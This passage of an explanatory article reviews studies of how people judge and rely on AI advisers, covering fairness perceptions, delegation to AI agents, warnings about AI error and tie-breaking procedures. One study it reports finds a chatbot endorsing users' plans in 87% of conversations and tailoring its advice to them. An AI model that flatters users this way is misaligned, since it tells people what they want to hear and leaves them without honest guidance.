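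Some participants also read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This claim made people think better of the manager, whether or not the manager used an algorithm. But when the claim was about an algorithm deciding alone, people considered the decision less fair than they did without the claim.

If participants had only discounted the claim as self-serving, their ratings would have stayed the same. The claim may have made them think about bias, or wonder why the company denied it. Either way, they couldn't check it and would presumably have reacted the same way to an algorithm that really was unbiased, so their suspicion didn't help them tell a fair algorithm from an unfair one. Piercy recommends that companies explain their decisions instead, for example by telling an applicant which qualification they lack. As in the promotion example, though,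 a biased adviser can give a good reason for every decision.

### Whose idea of fairness?

To score whether people recognise unfairness, researchers need to know which advisers are unfair. They can usually judge competence by looking up the right answer, but Verheyden and colleagues note that researchers have proposed more than fifty measures of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another.

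Suppose an adviser recommends which loan applications a bank should approve. Of 100 applicants from one town, 60 would repay the loan, and of 100 from another town, 30 would. An adviser that makes no mistakes will recommend exactly those 60 and 30 people. It treats all applicants who would repay the same way, but its impact ratio is 0.5, well below the usual warning level of 0.8. To recommend 45 people from each town, it would have to turn down 15 people from the first who would have repaid and approve 15 from the second who wouldn't. Two users may therefore disagree about whether the accurate adviser is fair even though both understand what it does.

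Verheyden and colleagues dealt with this problem by letting participants set the weight of each of the four measures. The weights could change which group came out worst, so the researchers took each participant's weights into account when marking the answers.

Studies find that people broadly agree on some questions of fairness. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about choosing job applicants to interview and one about releasing defendants on bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that either treated all groups equally, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured groups that had suffered discrimination. People of all political views and identities approved of the algorithm that treated all groups equally and condemned the one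 that favoured privileged groups.

Participants disagreed about the third algorithm. In the hiring experiment, liberals thought it as good as the algorithm that treated everyone equally, while conservatives thought it as bad as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, people from racial minorities and those from the dominant racial group split in the same way. Telling participants about past injustice in hiring or bail made no difference. Lima and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, have been marginalised.

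People's views can also depend on what they think caused a difference between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, whom they recruited mainly through technical mailing lists and data science groups, about systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. One question described a system trained only on Race A that was right 88% of the time and one trained only on Race B that was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems:

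| Combined system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal | 88% | 78% |

When participants had no information about the separate systems, or knew that these were equally accurate, they preferred equal accuracy. When they saw that the separate systems differed in accuracy, they often judged the combined system that kept this difference to be fairer, apparently because they took the difference as a sign that cancer was harder to detect in one group. That could justify rejecting the second system, which is worse for Race A than the third. It's harder to see what is unfair about the first, since it's at least as good as the third for everybody, but participants may have doubted that such a system was possible.

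This disagreement makes the CV experiment harder to interpret. Some participants who followed an adviser that recommended only non-white candidates may have noticed its bias and approved of it as a remedy for past discrimination. That can't explain most of the results, because participants were about as likely to follow an adviser that recommended only white candidates, but it may explain some of them. Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severely biased adviser followed racial stereotypes, compared with 49% when it went against those stereotypes.

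## Does a correct judgement change what people do?

Some participants in the CV experiment followed recommendations that they themselves rated as poor. Jones and colleagues similarly found that some people who never saw the right answers correctly judged that a good adviser was wrong less often than a bad one, but followed both about equally. People may therefore rely on an adviser poorly either because they misjudge it or because they fail to act on a correct judgement, and telling them more about the adviser can solve only the first problem.

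### Acting sensibly on wrong beliefs

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between two AI agents that would make decisions for them. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain prize or an 80% chance of a larger one, and then wrote instructions describing how they liked to choose. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but one saw the 13 choices and the other saw only the instructions. Participants picked one agent to choose for them in 13 new pairs, then made their own choices in the same pairs so the researchers could count how often each agent matched them.

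The agent that saw the choices matched participants 74% of the time, and the one with the instructions 71%. The first agent did better for 46% of participants, the second did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. Participants later guessed how well each agent had done, and 82% had picked the one they thought did at least as well as the other. But excluding ties, only 56% had picked the agent that did better, which is not reliably more than half. Always picking the agent that saw the choices would have been right about 62% of the time.

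So most people acted on their beliefs, and the beliefs were often wrong. However, participants made their guesses after picking an agent, so some may have adjusted the guess to fit the choice. The measure of who picked correctly is also noisy. With 13 pairs, a single answer changes an agent's score by about 8 percentage points, more than twice the average gap between the agents. Even someone who knew which agent understood them better would sometimes have picked the one that scored worse.

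People who picked the agent with the instructions expected it to do better, although on average it did worse. They may have overestimated how much their instructions conveyed. The instructions averaged 239 characters, while descriptions Claude wrote from the same 13 choices averaged 1,546. An agent that read Claude's description matched people 73% of the time.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) measured such beliefs directly. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions, such as how many tokens to give to a stranger or bet on a gamble. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when told to decide for a user, and earned a bonus for each prediction that came close.

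| Decision | People's own average | Their average prediction for the AI | AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also expected the AI to share their individual tastes. Someone who gave away ten more tokens than another person predicted the AI would give away about 3.5 more. This also happened with a decision participants had not made themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. Frequent users of AI did no better. In a follow-up, 300 other people projected their tastes onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate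 because the people they were predicting chose much as the predictors did.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what this means for delegation. In the model, a user loses points equal to the square of the distance between the choice made and the one they wanted. Suppose an AI always picks what suits the average person, and a user's ideal choice is 10 tokens away from that. If this user delegates, they will lose 10², or 100 points. But if they project 40% of their own taste onto the AI, they expect a distance of only 6 tokens and a loss of 36 points. Suppose also that working out the decision themselves would take effort worth 60 points, and that choosing without thinking would lose them more than 60. They will delegate, and end up 40 points worse off than if they had done the work.

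The model also implies that a better AI can harm people who underestimate its faults. Suppose a user perceives only half of an AI's bias, and would lose 100 points on average by choosing a standard option without thinking. If the AI is off by 21 tokens, the user thinks it is off by 10.5, expects to lose 110 points by following it, and sensibly ignores it. If a new version is off by 19, the user expects to lose only 90 points. If they would find the effort of working it out themselves worse than that loss, they hand over the decision and actually lose 361 points.

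Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so this over-delegation remains a prediction. Newer models may also make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think the mistake of assuming that an AI shares one's own tastes will last longer, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI.

### Following advice they doubted

The clearest cases of people acting against their own judgement come from a very small experiment. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people set up a laptop for working from home with help from a security chatbot. The tasks were choosing a password, configuring a firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock. The chatbot gave generally sound advice on each person's first three tasks. For the last two, the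 researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters.

The researchers classified participants as distrusting the bad version in 17 of 28 tasks, compared with 8 of 42 for the good version. But participants carried out bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, and four people who gave the chatbot very low ratings completed a task with it anyway. One of them had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another used its advice to open two risky ports in the firewall, then said they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help the average person secure a computer.

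These people had few alternatives. They had no internet access, the task descriptions told them to act on the chatbot's advice, and the laptop wasn't theirs. Leaving the firewall alone would have been safer, but someone who knows nothing about firewalls wouldn't know that. At home, they might have searched for a second opinion or given up.

Part of the problem was also that participants misjudged the chatbot. They tended to trust it more when it directed them correctly to a setting, regardless of what it told them to do there. One person's rating rose after the chatbot advised disabling the screen lock, apparently because they took its accurate directions as evidence that it was also competent at giving security advice.

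Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran a much larger experiment, with 572 people. About 150 gave advice, and the rest decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. People rated the AI far more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviations. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences could be due to chance.

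This is weak evidence that people fail to act on their opinions, because trusting one adviser more than another can only change what people do if the advisers recommend different things. When the advisers named a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The AI also endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who trusts an adviser that approves of their plan has no reason to change it. When the researchers asked the model how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the people it was talking to.

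There is also no correct amount to donate, so the ratings can't show that people judged the AI correctly. The experiment does show that people can rate AIs very differently without behaving differently, which is a good reason to measure reliance directly rather than infer it from ratings.

### Misjudging oneself

A person can judge an AI accurately and still use it badly if they misjudge their own ability. An AI that is right two thirds of the time can greatly help someone who is right half the time, but not if that person thinks they are more accurate than the AI and ignores its advice.

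*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people six hard logic questions with four options each. Participants answered each question, saw an AI's answer and could then switch to it. The AI was right on four of the six. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Final answers right |
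|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

People who overrated themselves would have scored 67% by copying the AI every time, much better than they did. The researchers conclude that overestimating their own ability leads people to underuse AI. Erlei and colleagues offered this as one explanation for why some people in their market delegated too little.

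But the researchers sorted people into groups using the same six answers they used to measure accuracy. Suppose two people both expect to get four right. One takes the AI's advice and gets four, and the other ignores it and gets three. The second person counts as overrating themselves, although both expected the same score. Ignoring the AI may therefore have caused some of the overestimates.

Some participants then did a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error in estimating it fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 on a second set of six. People who had overrated themselves went from 46% right to 51%, which could be due to chance, while those who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI. Luck probably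 explains part of both changes, because people who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six. People who received the tutorial did not do reliably better on the second set than people who didn't.

### Warnings and calls for scepticism

If people hold roughly the right opinion of an AI but forget to act on it, a reminder might be enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted 60 pictures of tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI labelled each picture. It was wrong on all ten samples of one kind, in which the majority was 60 to 40, and right on all the others. People who looked carefully could usually see these mistakes. In the third experiment, participants working without the AI misjudged only 4% of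 the samples it got wrong.

The table shows how often people with the AI made the same mistake as it did.

| Experiment | Message | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (165 people online) | The same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

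Stating the error rate helped in the first experiment, though the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no reliable difference in the third, which repeated the second and added a group that worked without the AI. The benefit could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points. Warned participants in the third experiment still made far more mistakes than the group without the AI, a comparison the other experiments did not include.

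In the first experiment, the messages didn't make people reject the AI's correct labels more often. They seem to have made people look more carefully, which was easy to do with these pictures. The warnings about answers on nanoparticles and skin lesions changed little, and participants couldn't check those answers.

Participants with fairly accurate estimates of the AI's error rate still accepted many of its mistakes. In the first experiment, the students who received no message estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they copied the most mistakes. In the third, people who had noticed errors gave a nearly correct estimate of about 20%, with or without a warning. They could have seen the right answer for themselves, but the two groups still accepted about a third of the AI's wrong labels. This is better evidence than the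 laptop experiment that people fail to act on a correct judgement, although knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't show which labels to check.

The warning may also have made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake once they no longer had its advice. When the researchers switched off the AI in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still made its mistake on 24% of samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. The unwarned group did reliably worse than the group that had never used the AI, but the warned group didn't reliably differ from either.

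Telling people to be sceptical has a mixed record too. Vicente and Matute cite work by Vered and colleagues, who told participants that an AI's advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it. The participants still followed its wrong recommendations. Researchers have also tried to give people a negative attitude to AI beforehand, without consistent success. In some studies, people who see an AI fail early follow it less, but they may then reject its good advice as well.

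In signal detection terms, a general call for scepticism raises the threshold for following advice without making anyone better at telling right from wrong. Whether this helps depends on where the threshold was. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI disagreed with people and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and wrong in about 13. People adopted 34% of the correct advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice, so they ended up with the right answer in about 17.5 of these disagreements. Copying the AI would have given them 21. If they had become more sceptical and adopted only 25% of the correct advice, with the same ability to tell right from wrong, they would have been right in about 16.5. Scepticism would have helped Shaw and Nave's participants, whose chatbot was wrong half the time, but it would have made the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets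 slightly less accurate.

### Keeping the two answers apart

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, called a hybrid confirmation tree, that doesn't require anyone to judge advice. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person's independent answer breaks the tie.

The researchers tested the procedure by combining answers that people in the ten datasets had given without help. It beat AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It also beat AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of which used the hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance.

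The procedure does better in cases where the person and the AI disagree. In those cases, the second people sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice. They were worse at rejecting its mistakes, which they did only 47% of the time. But the AI's corrections were right more often than wrong, so the second people still did better overall.

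Using these rates, we can calculate a d-prime for the second people as if they had been judging the AI's advice:

d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.53) ≈ 0.48

The figure for people who received advice was about 0.43, so the second people were hardly any better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They did better mainly because they had no first answer to defend. At the same rates, they would have reached the right answer in about 21 of the 34 disagreements, the same as if they had copied the AI. On average, the procedure recovers what people lose by sticking to their own answers. In datasets where people with advice already beat the AI alone, the procedure did better still.

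### When taking advice works better

Berger and colleagues also built a model that shows when advice should beat the tree. Let h be a person's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy. R is the share of right corrections that the person adopts and W the share of wrong ones. If the mistakes of the people and the AI are unrelated:

accuracy with advice = h × a + (1 − h) × a × R + h × (1 − a) × (1 − W)

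accuracy of the tree = h × a + (1 − h) × a × h + h × (1 − a) × h

The first term, for cases where both are right, is the same, but the tree replaces R and 1 − W with h, the chance that the second person is right. Someone taking advice must therefore be about as good at judging the AI's corrections as a second person would be at answering the question from scratch. When people and the AI are equally accurate, this requires a d-prime of 2 × z(h).

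If the AI is accurate enough, though, nobody needs to judge its corrections, because copying it beats the tree whenever:

a > h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The table applies both formulas.

| Accuracy of each person alone | Tree's accuracy with an equally accurate AI | d-prime needed to match it | AI accuracy above which copying beats the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.51 | 69% |
| 70% | 78% | 1.05 | 84% |
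| 80% | 90% | 1.68 | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 2.56 | 99% |

The d-prime of about 0.43 in the ten datasets is below every figure in the third column. People taking advice therefore need either much better discrimination or an AI that is clearly better than they are and that they are willing to follow.

The book reviews are an example of the first situation. People working alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so by this model someone taking advice would have needed a d-prime of about 2.3 to match the tree. The hotel reviews are an example of the second. The AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so the tree should reach only about 70%, because the second person is nearly guessing. A user could beat that by accepting slightly more than half of the AI's corrections, even with no ability to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

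The model correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons, including those with explanations. However, it overestimates the tree's performance because it assumes that mistakes are unrelated. When the AI was wrong, the second person was right only 47% of the time, presumably because some questions are hard for everybody.

The benefit of a second person depends on how accurate that person is. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people with low accuracy gained 17 percentage points over AI advice when a highly accurate person broke the ties, and lost about one point when the second person was as weak as they were. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving experts for cases where the first person and the AI disagree, which made up between 22% and 49% of the total. The second people in these data didn't know they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who knows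 a junior colleague and an AI disagree might answer differently, and no experiment in the reanalysis tested this.

Someone using a chatbot alone usually has no second person to ask. They can get something close to a second opinion by asking a friend the same question without mentioning the chatbot's answer, but that is only worth the trouble if the friend is likely to know.
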